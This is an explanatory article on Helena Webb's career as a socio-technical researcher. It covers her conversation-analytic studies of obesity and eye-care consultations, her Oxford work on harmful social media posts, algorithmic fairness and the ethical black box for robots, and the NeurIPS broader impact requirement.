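# Helena Webb: career and work as a socio-technical researcher at Oxford and Nottingham

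## Who is Helena Webb, and what research training did she have?

Helena Webb is a social scientist who studies how people and technologies shape each other. She describes herself as a socio-technical researcher, a term for someone who examines a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. She took her first degree in Social and Political Sciences at the University of Cambridge. She completed a master's in Social Research Methods at the University of Nottingham in 2004–5 and stayed for a PhD, submitting her thesis in May 2009. From 2009 to 2014 she was a researcher at King's College London. In November 2014 she joined the Department of Computer Science at Oxford, where she worked on social media, algorithms and robots. In August 2021 she moved to the School of Computer Science at Nottingham, where she is an Assistant Professor. Most of these dates come from her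 University of Oxford and University of Nottingham staff profiles, both titled *Helena Webb*.

All three of Webb's degrees are in social science. She learned the skill she took into computing, the close study of recorded talk, in two hospital clinics for people with obesity.

### Recording the clinics

During her master's year, Webb sat in on a weekly weight management clinic at a local hospital and wrote up the consultations afterwards from memory. She grew frustrated because she could remember only the gist of the exchanges that interested her. Sociologists had written a good deal about what the label "obese" means, but much less about what happens to people after a doctor applies it. In her doctoral thesis, *Doctor-patient interactions during medical consultations about obesity*, Webb (2009) set out to fill that gap using recordings. The Economic and Social Research Council funded her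 doctorate, and Robert Dingwall, Alison Pilnick and Ruth Parry supervised it.

Webb used conversation analysis, the turn-by-turn study of recorded talk to find out how people use it to get things done. Researchers begin by recording a conversation that would have happened anyway. Webb had planned to use a small audio recorder, but she noticed long silences in the consultations. A silence might mean that the doctor was reading his notes or that the conversation had run into trouble, and she could not have told which from sound alone, so she used video. She put the camera in a corner, behind the patients for most of the visit, and waited outside. The doctor had a remote control and paused filming when a patient had to undress for an examination.

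Eighteen patients took part, ten from the weight management clinic and eight from a clinic for people with both diabetes and obesity. One doctor, whom Webb calls Dr Lin, saw them all. Filming began in October 2006 and stopped after nine months instead of the planned twelve, because Dr Lin was leaving for another hospital. By then Webb had 39 usable recordings, about 13 hours of film.

The next step is transcription, which records far more than the words. Webb's key to the symbols is in the second volume of her thesis. Numbers in brackets give the length of a silence in tenths of a second, and square brackets mark where two people start to overlap. Colons show a stretched sound, capitals show loudness, and commas and full stops show the movement of the voice, not grammar. Where a glance or a movement mattered, Webb added a still from the video with the faces blurred. She treated the film as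 the data and the transcript as a partial record of it.

In this kind of work, a finding is a recurring pattern that the analyst can point to in the recordings. Webb began with "unmotivated looking", conversation analysts' term for watching without a hypothesis. Once a type of exchange caught her attention, she collected every instance, analysed each in sequence, and compared them, looking especially closely at any that broke the pattern. Analysts judge what a remark does mainly by how the next speaker treats it.

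Webb analysed how the doctor opened 34 consultations. In 23 of them the doctor used the wording of an everyday greeting, and in 17 he simply asked "How are you?" Patients still replied with news of their weight, their drugs or their joints. They could tell that the question was medical from its timing. It came after the small talk, usually when the patient had sat down and the doctor was looking at them, and often after a drawn-out "So". In one consultation the patient asked Dr Lin how he was doing. Dr Lin answered, but did not ask the same of the patient until he had introduced a medical student and offered the patient a seat. The patient then reported that his knee was 95 per cent better.

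### Moral work: the patient who had his knee done

While observing the clinics, Webb found that she could consistently predict from a patient's first answer whether the scales would show a loss, even when the patient had not mentioned weight. She wanted to know what in the answers allowed her to do this. She published her explanation in the journal *Sociology of Health & Illness* as *I've put weight on cos I've bin inactive, cos I've 'ad me knee done* (Webb, 2009), a title taken from one patient's reply.

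The thesis contains a line-by-line reading of that reply. Dr Lin asks how things have been since the last visit. The patient, given the pseudonym Ian, hesitates, then says he has put on weight because having his knee done has left him inactive. The doctor acknowledges this. Ian adds that he might be getting a gastric band in February and is working towards that.

Webb infers from these few seconds that the repeated "cos" links weight, inactivity and surgery in a causal chain, with the operation as the root cause. Ian's phrasing presents the operation as something done to him, so the inactivity and weight gain also become things that happened to him. When he turns to the gastric band, his grammar changes to make him the one doing the working. On her reading, in two consecutive answers he presents the bad news as outside his control and the effort towards a cure as his own.

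Other patients did similar things. The man with the improving knee had given up swimming after two sessions. He said that a practitioner at another hospital had told him to stop, then immediately mentioned that he had been going to the gym. A woman whom Webb calls Becky told a long story about the side effects of a weight-loss drug before admitting that she had gained weight. She had better news, as another hospital had just put her on its waiting list for surgery, but Webb suggests that the drug story was a better defence against the weight gain the scales were about to show.

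Webb calls this "moral work", meaning talk that gives information while also presenting the speaker's conduct as right or wrong. Patients took credit when they implied success and resisted blame when they implied a lack of it. In both cases, they presented themselves as knowledgeable about their condition and willing to try. Webb connects this with the "sick role", the sociologist Talcott Parsons's idea that society excuses sick people from ordinary duties on condition that they try to get well. The doctor contributed by asking questions open enough to let patients choose what to report, and by rarely challenging their accounts. Webb concludes that doctor and patient together make obesity a moral matter as well as a medical one.

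"I've had my knee done" is also the ordinary English way to mention an operation, so the phrase could not support the argument alone. The contrast with Ian's next sentence strengthens the argument, as does the recurrence of the pattern across the collection. Whether the knee really caused the weight gain and whether Ian meant to defend himself are separate questions. Conversation analysts are wary of explaining what people do by what goes on in their heads, and Webb keeps to what can be observed in the talk.

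The thesis also considers official guidance from 2006, which told clinicians to praise patients' successes, however small, at every opportunity. When Webb tried to collect examples of praise, she could not reliably tell which remarks were compliments. "You look well" is a pleasantry at a party, but from an obesity specialist it may be a clinical assessment. Patients tended to play down praise while insisting on their own right to judge how they were doing. Webb argued that guidance should start from how consultations actually run, and she returned to the subject at King's in *Naturally Occurring Interactions and Guidance Codifications in Healthcare Communication Analysis* (Webb, 2013).

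### Eye examinations at King's College London

Webb's first post after her doctorate was in the Work, Interaction and Technology research centre at King's, where her colleagues included Christian Heath and Dirk vom Lehn. The centre specialises in video-based field studies, in which researchers analyse talk, gesture and the use of objects in recordings of real workplaces. Her doctoral work had already taken a partly similar approach, and at King's she began to study the equipment in the room as well. She worked on projects about obesity management, electronic health records and robotic surgery, and on a study of optometry (the testing of eyesight and eye health) that led to a group of papers in 2013.

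*The problem with "problems"* (Webb, vom Lehn and colleagues, 2013) examines the start of a consultation, which was also the subject of Webb's thesis chapter. It analyses 66 eye examinations to see what happens when the optometrist opens by asking about problems with the eyes. People who had requested an appointment mostly reported a problem, and the visit became about solving it. People who had come for a routine check often reported none, and the visit became a general assessment. Those who came for a routine check and did have a problem tended to mention it late or play it down. According to the paper, these findings have practical implications for diagnosis and treatment. One plausible risk is that an optometrist who moves on too quickly from the opening question will miss a symptom the client was about to mention.

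The second paper concerned subjective refraction, the test that helps an optometrist decide what corrective lens a client needs. The client responds to a series of stimuli, and must do so without reflection for the results to be reliable. The optometrist therefore has to secure the client's active cooperation while discouraging them from thinking about their answers. In *Engendering response*, Webb, Heath and colleagues (2013) examined how optometrists do this, and found that optometrists' talk, posture and movement affect the quality of the client's response.

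*Assessing Distance Vision as Interactional Achievement* (vom Lehn, Webb and colleagues, 2013), a companion paper on reading the letter chart, shows the method in more detail. It drew on 62 consultations by nine optometrists in six practices. The researchers set a camcorder on a tripod and left the room, returning only to change tapes. In one fragment, the optometrist asks for the smallest line the client can read, covers the client's left eye, and turns to the desk where the chart's remote control lies. The client hesitates, then begins to read just as the optometrist turns back towards her. She probably paused because the optometrist had turned away, which an audio recording would not have shown.

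The same authors describe how the optometrist turns such moments into a score. The optometrist first lets the client get used to the task, so that nerves do not spoil the result. Once the client has struggled with a line, the optometrist encourages them to try the next one down, and turns the quality of that reading into a figure for sharpness of sight. Sociologists call this conversion of unlike qualities into comparable numbers "commensuration". On this account, the optometrist and client use the chart to produce the measurement together, and the optometrist has to judge how well the client is reading.

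Webb also joined a collaboration with the College of Optometrists, the profession's UK body, that produced and delivered communication skills training for people working in eye care.

### What small collections of recordings can establish

Methods like these are good at showing that a practice exists and how people carry it out, down to details that nobody in the room would remember. They are much weaker at showing how common the practice is. Every clinic recording in the thesis features the same doctor, Dr Lin, so some of what looks like the structure of an obesity consultation may be Dr Lin's habit. For ethical reasons, Webb also left out patients with limited English, those with learning disabilities and those under 16. She offers her counts as a guide only to her own recordings. She also reports a stronger reply to critics of small samples, which goes back to Harvey Sacks, a founder of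 conversation analysis. He argued that the practices of conversation are universal, so researchers can learn as much from one source as from a hundred. That may be true of something as basic as taking turns, but it is harder to accept for the way one specialist opens an appointment.

Critics also object that people behave differently when filmed. Webb's patients often told her that they had forgotten the camera, but some joked about it, and some strengthened a complaint about their GP by adding that they didn't mind saying it on camera. Dr Lin sometimes used the camera as a reason not to join in. Conversation analysts answer that such reactions are also social action, and so are legitimate to study. This is a fair point, but it leaves open how the same patients would have complained without a camera.

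A few dozen recordings also cannot show that one way of speaking leads to better health. Researchers need comparison groups to establish cause and effect, and Webb's thesis includes an example, a 2007 study by John Heritage and colleagues. Patients listed their concerns before seeing the doctor. Some doctors then asked whether there was "something else" to discuss and others whether there was "anything else", and patients who heard "something" were far more likely to raise a further concern. Webb later co-authored a 2018 cohort study, listed among her publications by the University of Oxford, of how patients responded to brief weight-loss advice from GPs and what they did next. She has also continued to study talk closely. *Talking delicately* (Tremblett, Webb and colleagues, 2022) examines how clinicians offer weight-loss advice that the patient has not asked for.

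### Responsible research and innovation

Webb had filmed optometrists using tools designed long before. At Oxford she began to work on technologies that were still being developed, and for this she needed a second set of ideas, known as responsible research and innovation (RRI). RRI, which some writers call responsible innovation, is the practice of anticipating a technology's effects and involving those affected while it is still being made. The University of Oxford describes one of her projects there in these terms, as a process that takes account of the views of a wide range of people to influence the direction of an innovation.

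The AREA framework is a scheme for doing this, and its initials stand for Anticipation, Reflection, Engagement and Action. Anticipation means thinking ahead about what a technology might do, including its unintended effects. Reflection means that researchers examine their own purposes and assumptions. Engagement means involving the people the technology will affect, and action means changing the work in response to what researchers learn from the other three.

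## What did Webb study at Oxford about social media and algorithms?

At Oxford, Webb joined the Human Centred Computing group under Marina Jirotka, who has spent her career applying an understanding of how people work together to the engineering of computer systems. Jirotka's University of Oxford staff profile, *Marina Jirotka*, describes research that combines social science with computer science to build and evaluate technology responsibly. Webb took part in three of the group's projects on life online. The first was about harmful posts, and the other two were about the algorithms that decide what people see and get.

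### Digital Wildfire: who should govern harmful posts?

Webb came to Oxford in November 2014 to work on Digital Wildfire, a project funded by the Economic and Social Research Council. Her collaborators included Rob Procter, a computer scientist at Warwick, and a group at Cardiff. The project's name comes from a 2013 World Economic Forum report, which used "digital wildfire" to mean false or harmful content that spreads so fast online that it does damage before the police or the news media can respond.

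Such content is hard to govern because it spreads quickly. The team reviewed the options in England and Wales and found that most work too late. Prosecutors act after a post has spread, and reach only a few of the people who shared it. Platforms rely heavily on users' reports, which take time to process. Employers' and schools' social media policies mainly protect the institution's own reputation. Users, by contrast, can challenge or correct a post while it is still spreading. The team asked experts how far governments could rely on this, and measured what happened on Twitter when users tried it.

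The expert study was a policy Delphi, in which a coordinator questions a panel several times, sending everyone an anonymous summary of the answers between rounds. It aims to map disagreement, so minority views are kept to the end. Anonymity frees panellists such as civil servants from defending an official position. Edwards, Webb and colleagues approached 56 people for *Forecasting the governance of harmful social media communications* (2020), among them lawyers, researchers and staff of social media companies. Nineteen answered the first round, 17 the second and 13 the third. Panellists answered open questions in the first round, rated the technical and political feasibility of a list of measures on separate five-point scales in the second, and judged the likelihood of five possible futures in the third.

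The panel disagreed about whether "digital wildfire" was a useful term. One lawyer objected that it makes the spread of content sound out of control and could help to justify unnecessary regulation. A majority judged only two measures to be both technically and politically feasible: using education and public campaigns to encourage users to regulate themselves, and adding "panic" and report buttons that users can press to call in a platform's administrators.

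Most of the panel expected liberal democracies to focus on users' self-regulation and to tolerate continuing harm to vulnerable groups in order to keep social media open. Edwards and colleagues call this tolerance "accommodation" and doubt that it can last. They expect the debate to turn instead to disrupting harmful posts with software that people regularly retrain and that the public can scrutinise, an idea that only a minority of the panel raised.

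Thirteen people are too few to represent their professions, but the method does not require a representative panel. The panel's forecast has proved only partly accurate. The UK government proposed a legal duty of care for social media companies in 2019, and Parliament later passed the Online Safety Act 2023, so at least one liberal democracy has relied more on enforcement than the panel expected.

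### Does answering back work?

In *A Study of Cyber Hate on Twitter*, Procter, Webb and colleagues (2019) used real exchanges to test the case for self-regulation. They studied counter-speech, or replies that challenge a hateful post.

Webb and her colleagues started by applying conversation analysis, the method Webb had used in the clinics, to a tweet and its replies. The newspaper columnist Katie Hopkins had tweeted that ginger babies are "so much harder to love". None of those words is offensive alone, so a filter for banned words would miss the insult, which comes from setting these babies apart from all others. One reply began "What gives you the right", which is grammatically a question, but the writer ended it with an exclamation mark and then called the tweet a disgrace. The researchers got consent from the two people whose replies they printed, but did not ask Hopkins, who tweets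 as part of her public work.

For the statistical part, the team collected 300 threads from three accounts that repost sexist, racist and homophobic tweets so that their followers will challenge them. Four outside annotators labelled the replies, and the team discarded any post on which fewer than three agreed. The team then used a linear regression to estimate which features were associated with longer threads, treating length as a proxy for potential harm.

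The number of hateful posts in a thread made no significant difference to its length. Threads were longer when they had more disagreeing posts, but shorter when more people disagreed. Procter and colleagues conclude that a few people arguing will keep a hateful thread going, while many people objecting will end it sooner. They advise accounts that expose hate to gain more followers and get them to join in.

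The figures support a narrower claim, that of two threads with equal numbers of participants and objections, the one with more objectors tends to be shorter. For racist threads even this is uncertain, because the estimate is less than twice its standard error. Each coefficient describes the effect of changing one variable while the others stay fixed, but a newcomer who posts one objection changes three at once: the number of objectors, the number of disagreeing posts and the number of participants. For sexist threads the three coefficients are −7.51, 4.64 and 2.87, which add up to almost exactly zero. The sum is about one extra post for racist threads and two-thirds of a post for homophobic ones, so the model does not predict that one more objector will shorten a thread.

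Thread length is also a doubtful measure of harm, because a long thread full of objections may be better for the people it targets than a short one that nobody challenged. Procter and colleagues themselves raise another danger, "digilantism", the aggressive public shaming of people a crowd judges to have done wrong.

The team also trained software to recognise counter-speech. It identified hateful posts fairly well but caught only 6 of the 48 replies that the annotators had labelled as disagreement or insults. The software had very few examples to learn from and relied on counts of words and grammatical patterns, so the result is little evidence of what current language models could do. The regression appears to use the same small set of labelled objections, which is another reason to be cautious about its findings.

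### The Lords inquiry on children and the internet

Digital Wildfire also produced teaching materials for schools. Webb writes on her University of Oxford profile that the project contributed to "the government's inquiry on Children and the Internet". The House of Lords Select Committee on Communications, which is part of Parliament rather than the government, ran the inquiry, with Jirotka as specialist adviser. According to UnBias (2017), the website of Webb's next project, UnBias team member Derek McAuley gave evidence in person, after making a written submission with Ansgar Koene and Elvira Perez Vallejos. Baroness Kidron mentioned Digital Wildfire on the BBC's *Today* programme the morning the committee's report came out, according to the University of Oxford's *A Digital Wildfire we’re happy to spread*.

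The House of Lords report *Growing up with the internet*, published in March 2017, found that self-regulation was "underperforming". It was referring to self-regulation by companies, whereas the Delphi panel had mostly meant self-regulation by users. The report called for a code of conduct with minimum standards, government action if the industry failed to comply, and a Children's Digital Champion in the Cabinet Office. It also called for better teaching of digital skills, which was close to the measure the panel had thought most feasible.

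Witnesses disagreed about whether to go further. John Carr, of a coalition of children's charities, argued that companies launching an online service should owe children a duty of care, just as a manufacturer has to show that a new toaster is fit to sell. Wendy Grossman answered that policymakers would struggle to define such a duty for technologies still at the research stage, and that requiring permission in advance would reverse Britain's long-standing policy of welcoming online business.

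### UnBias and its fairness toolkit

UnBias addressed the difficulty of objecting to algorithms, such as those that rank search results or allocate places on a course. Users can see harmful posts and object to them, but the people an algorithm affects rarely know how it works. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded the project from September 2016 to November 2018. Webb and Menisha Patel worked on it at Oxford, Koene and Perez Vallejos at Nottingham, and Michael Rovatsos at Edinburgh. Webb continued to write papers with these colleagues for years afterwards.

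One of the project's questions was whether algorithms are ever neutral. Webb says on a University of Oxford page that they can shape people's experience online for better and for worse. She adds that the team spent a lot of time helping the public understand what algorithms are. For this they made a "fairness toolkit", a free set of activities that prompt users to reflect on bias, rights and fairness online. It was meant both to inform people and to start a public conversation. Webb and several UnBias colleagues later published a paper on TrustScapes, a tool with a similar purpose. According to the University of Nottingham's *Dr HELENA WEBB's Outputs*, the tool visually records what people worry about online and what they would like policymakers to do.

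### Choosing an algorithm: the 2019 study

Calls for transparency usually assume that people can make use of what companies disclose. In 2019, Webb, Patel and colleagues tested this assumption in *It would be pretty immoral to choose a random algorithm* by giving people several algorithms and asking which they would use.

The task came from a real case in which a university had to assign 34 coursework topics to 34 students, one each. Every student rated every topic from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). If uᵢ is the rating that student i gave to the topic they end up with, the total happiness of an allocation is Σuᵢ. Its total distance, a measure of inequality, is Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ|, the sum of the gaps between each student's rating and every other student's. The researchers ran five algorithms on ratings that real students had given.

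| Algorithm | What it does | Total happiness | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Minimises distance, but keeps at least 70% of the highest possible total happiness | 168 | 252 |
| A2 | Raises the lowest individual rating as far as possible, with the same 70% floor | 185 | 1,454 |
| A3 | Maximises total happiness | 213 | 994 |
| A4 | Raises the lowest individual rating as far as possible | 178 | 1,452 |
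| A5 | Minimises distance | 136 | 132 |

A3 gives an average rating of about 6.3 out of 7. A5 gives an average of exactly 4, the score for "indifferent", with hardly any variation, so its results are equal but almost nobody is pleased with them. A3 also produces less inequality than A2 or A4, even though it takes no account of equality. A2 and A4 protect the worst-off student but let everyone else's results vary widely.

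Thirty-nine people took part, in four groups: 9 computer science undergraduates, 7 postgraduates and researchers in computer science, 10 people with postgraduate experience in social science or law, and 13 working professionals. They first saw only the results of each algorithm, chose one or more algorithms as their most and least preferred, and wrote down why. After a group discussion of 10 to 20 minutes, they received a short description of how each algorithm worked, chose again and held a second discussion.

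Algorithm A3 was the favourite in both rounds, with 27 selections in the first and 24 in the second, though almost half of the preferences went to other algorithms. About 30% of the first-round selections changed in the second round, and eight people switched to the algorithm they had liked least. Support for algorithms that balance two aims also grew in the second round.

The questionnaire asked which algorithm people preferred and did not mention fairness, but participants talked about it anyway, and the paper's title comes from one of them. Participants disagreed about what fairness required. Some wanted everyone to be at least slightly happy, while others accepted more variation as long as nobody was very unhappy. One rejected A5 because, in their view, equality means taking account of people's circumstances, not treating everyone the same. Another brought up merit, saying that a student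 "may not deserve a better topic".

Participants also wanted to know about the situation, often more than about the technical details. They asked whether the students were generally unhappy and how much a bad topic would matter. One was relaxed about A3 because getting a dull project is "not that big of a deal". Participants disagreed about whether a computer should make the choice. One thought an algorithm would be fairer than a professor, who knows the students and may have favourites. Another would rather trust the professor, who might see potential that a student's own ratings do not show.

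Webb and colleagues conclude that no algorithm is likely to count as fair everywhere, so regulators should set requirements for each area of use. They also write that people can agree on which algorithms are definitely unfair. Their results give that claim little support, because choices of the least preferred algorithm varied about as much as choices of the favourite.

The researchers acknowledge a more basic limit in the design. Participants received the explanations after hearing one another's arguments, so nobody can tell which of the two changed their minds. A comparison group that had the discussion without the explanations would have helped separate the two effects. The sample was small and highly educated, the professionals already had an interest in the subject, and the numerical results were not statistically significant. Some participants without a technical background could not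 follow the questionnaire until the researchers explained it at length. This suggests that publishing a description of an algorithm would, on its own, do little to help most of the people the algorithm affects.

### Raising the stakes

In *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of ‘Fairer’ Algorithms*, a larger follow-up that changed what was at stake for the students, Webb, Davoust and colleagues collected 106 sets of choices, 72 through an online questionnaire and 34 in focus groups in Austria and the UK. In one scenario, 48 computer science students needed an optional course worth 5% of the year's credit. In the other, medical students needed a specialism that would largely determine their careers. Some of the new algorithms favoured students with high grades.

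Participants again reached no consensus, but their preferences differed from those in the earlier study, where the total-maximising algorithm had come first. This time, 77% of choices went to algorithms that guaranteed every student a minimum level of happiness, and 17% went to those that simply maximised total happiness. One possible reason for the change is that A3 happened to do well on both happiness and equality with the earlier study's ratings, so people who liked its results may not have been endorsing its rule.

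When the scenario changed from optional courses to medicine, many participants gave more weight to grades. One wrote that the change made them "think the opposite" of their previous answer. The Austrian groups mostly rejected any use of grades and linked this to their school system's principle of leaving no one behind. Others objected that grades partly reflect wealth and class. One participant noticed that a student could cheat most of the algorithms by rating one specialism 7 and the rest 1.

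The follow-up gives better evidence that lay people can judge algorithms when someone explains them well. Fewer than five of the written comments from non-technical participants suggested a misunderstanding, although those participants made up only about a fifth of the sample. Webb and colleagues propose that designers collect judgements like these before they build a system. This would show designers what people disagree about, but would still leave them with a hard choice when the judgements conflict, as happened here over grades.

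Commercial secrecy is an obstacle to consulting the public in this way. In their 2019 paper, Webb and Patel's team cite a US defendant who was refused access to the workings of the software that had scored his risk of reoffending. The follow-up offers a partial answer, because people can debate what a system should aim for without seeing how it works. They would still need some way to check that the finished system works toward that aim.

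### Policy work and ReEnTrust

Webb, Koene and Patel took these concerns to policymakers in *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency*, a 2019 report they wrote with others for the European Parliament's panel on science and technology. The University of Oxford lists the report among Webb's publications. In July 2019 Webb and Jirotka also discussed the opportunities and challenges of algorithmic decision-making in a video interview for a German website, reframe[Tech]'s *3 questions for … Marina Jirotka and Helena Webb* (2019).

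By then the UnBias team had started a successor project, ReEnTrust, with EPSRC funding from December 2018. After studying what people find unfair in UnBias, the team now looked for mechanisms to build trust between users and algorithmic systems. Webb began on ReEnTrust as a researcher co-investigator, a post that combines research with shared responsibility for the project. She later moved to its advisory board, and her main work at Oxford became RoboTIPS, Jirotka's project on responsible robots. In 2023, Webb, Patel, Perez Vallejos, Rovatsos, Jirotka and others published *Navigating the labyrinth of RI through a practical application*, a case study of using the AREA framework in a cross-disciplinary research project. That project was probably ReEnTrust, because its team overlaps with the paper's authors.

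## What did Webb's Oxford work say about robots and the ethics of AI research?

From 2019 Webb worked mainly on robots that share space with people, such as care robots, robot toys and driverless cars. Her project, RoboTIPS, was an EPSRC fellowship awarded to Jirotka that ran from March 2019 to February 2024, according to UWE Bristol's *RoboTIPS Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy*. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at UWE Bristol, oversaw the engineering. According to the RoboTIPS website, Webb did fieldwork with robotics professionals to find out what the project's main invention would need to do, helped to test it in mock incidents, and discussed its design and policy implications with outside groups.

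### The ethical black box

That invention was the ethical black box, a recorder inside a robot that logs what the robot did and why, so that people can investigate incidents. Winfield and Jirotka had proposed it in 2017, modelling it on the aircraft flight recorder. They called it ethical because they thought it would be unethical not to have one. In *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, a UWE Bristol blog post, Winfield argued that the law should require a standard recorder in all robots and some other AI systems.

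A robot takes in readings from its sensors, makes a decision, and sends commands to its motors. The recorder copies data from all three stages and stamps each record with the date and time. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), a chapter that Webb co-wrote, lists what the recorder would store for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors: camera images, sound, touches on its screen, battery level, internet connection status and its position in the room. The recorder would also store the command sent to each joint and the position the joint reached, which would help an investigator tell a bad decision from a jammed motor.

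Winfield, van Maris and colleagues later drafted an open standard for the device, without Webb, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. The memory holds a fixed number of records, and when it is full, each new record replaces the oldest. The draft includes a field for the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, but this field is optional, as are the sensor and motor fields, so a manufacturer could follow the draft without recording why the robot acted as it did.

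### From the record to a cause

Winfield and colleagues use a fictional accident to show how an investigation would work. Rose, an elderly woman, lives in a retirement flat with a robot that should call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her on the floor, and the robot has not raised an alarm. Investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic and the cleaner, then extract the robot's data for the past 24 hours. The data contain no record of the fall, but they show that the robot kept losing its connection to the flat's central hub, that its navigation sensors were producing errors, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection.

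The investigators then use why-because analysis to link the facts in a graph of causes. They test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. Rose fell because she climbed on a chair to reach a high cupboard, so the robot did not cause the accident. The alarm failed because the robot was too far away to hear her, the cleaner's disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors, and the lost connection cut it off from the sensors in the flat. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it depended on the same hub. The investigators recommend a backup connection through the mobile phone network, and a robot that reports faults to an engineer instead of to Rose. They needed the interviews as well as the log, because only the cleaner could tell them about the disinfectant.

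The chapter treats learning as the purpose of an investigation and describes how aviation separates learning from blame so that people will speak openly. A year earlier, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues had also described the recorder as a way to map where responsibility lies. The two aims can conflict, since a manufacturer may hand over a log more readily if nobody can use it in court. Investigators would depend on manufacturers' cooperation because social robots had no equivalent of the air accident authorities.

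### What witnesses remember

During the pandemic, Webb led a study of the human side of such investigations. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) reports 22 online interviews from November 2020. Each participant imagined being Rose's 70-year-old neighbour. The researcher told the story like a game master, showed drawings of the flats, and asked what the participant would do at each point. The researcher then played the manager of the complex and asked what the neighbour had seen.

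All but three participants noticed Rose's robot and took it into account without prompting. But when they testified minutes later, several did not recall that it had spoken or moved closer, even when the researcher asked. These gaps in memory support the case for a recorder. Webb had once started recording clinic consultations for a similar reason, because her own memory of them was patchy.

The interviews are weaker evidence of what people would do in an emergency. Participants knew the study was about robots, and Webb and colleagues suspect some gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Only two said they would check whether Rose's door was unlocked, while several went home to fetch their own robot first. The drawings also failed to convey that Rose's robot was moving back and forth and might have hit her legs. But the format let the team rehearse an accident cheaply, and nobody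 showed signs of distress.

### The staged accident

The team went on to stage accidents with real robots. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one from February 2024. (This is Nicola Webb of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, not Helena Webb.) Volunteers acted out a warehouse accident involving an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer to lift. "Paul", the wearer, scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Paul then ignores advice to take a break, and a box hits him in the face while he is lifting alone. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole plot. Two investigators then inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the log, which held 12 readings per second.

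They were confident that the exoskeleton had lost power in the second accident, because every reading had dropped to zero when Paul fell. The organisers had in fact disconnected it. They could not establish whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors. Their recommendations included a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton freezing under load and an alarm for failed sensors.

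Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but acknowledge that a broken recorder could produce the same zeros. They propose a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot was on and working. The investigation was right about the power, but it was a single exercise run by the recorder's own designers, so it cannot show how often other investigators would be right.

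The investigators objected more broadly that data logs from such recorders can be persuasive and misleading, because they record only part of what happened. Webb and colleagues had anticipated this in 2019, when they wrote that nobody should take a robot's account at face value, and that safety comes from a human investigation that compares the record with witness accounts and expert advice. This is a good reply if investigators can understand the record, but the two in Bristol found the data hard to interpret and had no exoskeleton specialist on their team. Afterwards they thought they should have read the log before the interviews, although they saw a risk that it would steer their questions.

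RoboTIPS also aimed to let users ask a robot "why did you just do that?" To answer from the log, the robot's control system would have to read its own recorder, which would break the rule that data flows only one way. Work on dialogue between people and robots continued in 2022, after Webb had left Oxford. *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, which she co-wrote with Kunze, Gunes and colleagues, proposes robots that work alongside people and can answer questions about themselves.

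### Who does a robot's route serve?

A robot can also treat people unfairly when it is working as designed. *Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, Jirotka, Webb and colleagues, 2020) examined how this happens when a robot chooses a route. For example, in an invented town, a rescue drone is based in the centre, where 100 students live, and 100 older residents live further out. The drone's battery lasts for only one of three routes.

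| Route | Students found | Older residents found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 60 |

A planner that maximises the number of people found will choose A, which gives an older resident a one in ten chance of rescue. A planner that follows a rule based on the philosopher John Rawls will choose B, the best option for the worst-off group. "Demographic parity" requires every group to have the same chance, so a planner that follows it will choose C, even though both groups would do better under B.

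Brandão and colleagues simulated a similar problem with census data for the city of Oxford. When the drone searched thoroughly around the centre, more than half of the people on its route were aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15% of the city. This happened because students live in the centre, not because the drone was programmed to favour young people. Routes that took age into account lowered the figure to between 17% and 22%, and one of them reached slightly more people than the simple search. Among these routes, though, the drone found fewer people on those that came closer to parity. When it was required to find equal numbers of men and women, it found fewer of both.

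Such rules are also hard to build into ordinary route-planning software. The software scores each step separately and adds up the scores, but a step's effect on the age balance depends on everyone the drone has already found. When the researchers used a step-by-step approximation, the route was about twice as far from parity.

Brandão and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers the range of possible trade-offs before anyone deploys the robot. They do not claim that parity is the right goal, and note that disaster ethics prioritizes the people most at risk. Their simulation demonstrates hidden bias well, but it relies on census data, which shows where people live, and they may be somewhere else during an earthquake.

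### The broader impact requirement

According to the navigation paper, designers should think about consequences early. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking everyone who submitted a paper to do something similar. Carina Prunkl, Carolyn Ashurst, Markus Anderljung, Webb, Jan Leike and Allan Dafoe assessed the experiment in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

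NeurIPS required papers to include a broader impact statement on the possible social consequences of the research, good and bad. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but they could flag ethical concerns. Thirteen flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that their authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

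Prunkl and colleagues see four possible benefits, which they compare to the AREA framework. Researchers know their methods well, so they may anticipate uses and technical failures that others would miss. Early warning gives policymakers and other researchers time to act. Writing a statement may make researchers reflect on what to work on next, and comparing statements would show where the field agrees or disagrees about risks.

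The paper gives at least as much space to what could go wrong. Statements may be vague, biased or speculative. Researchers may come to resent the task, or believe that writing a paragraph has dealt with the ethics. Readers may feel falsely reassured, and the field may split along political lines. Employers have reasons to play down risks, and authors facing a deadline have little reason to spend time on a passage that hardly affects acceptance. In an earlier British experiment, a funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their projects. None mentioned future effects on society, and some said they felt "out of their depth".

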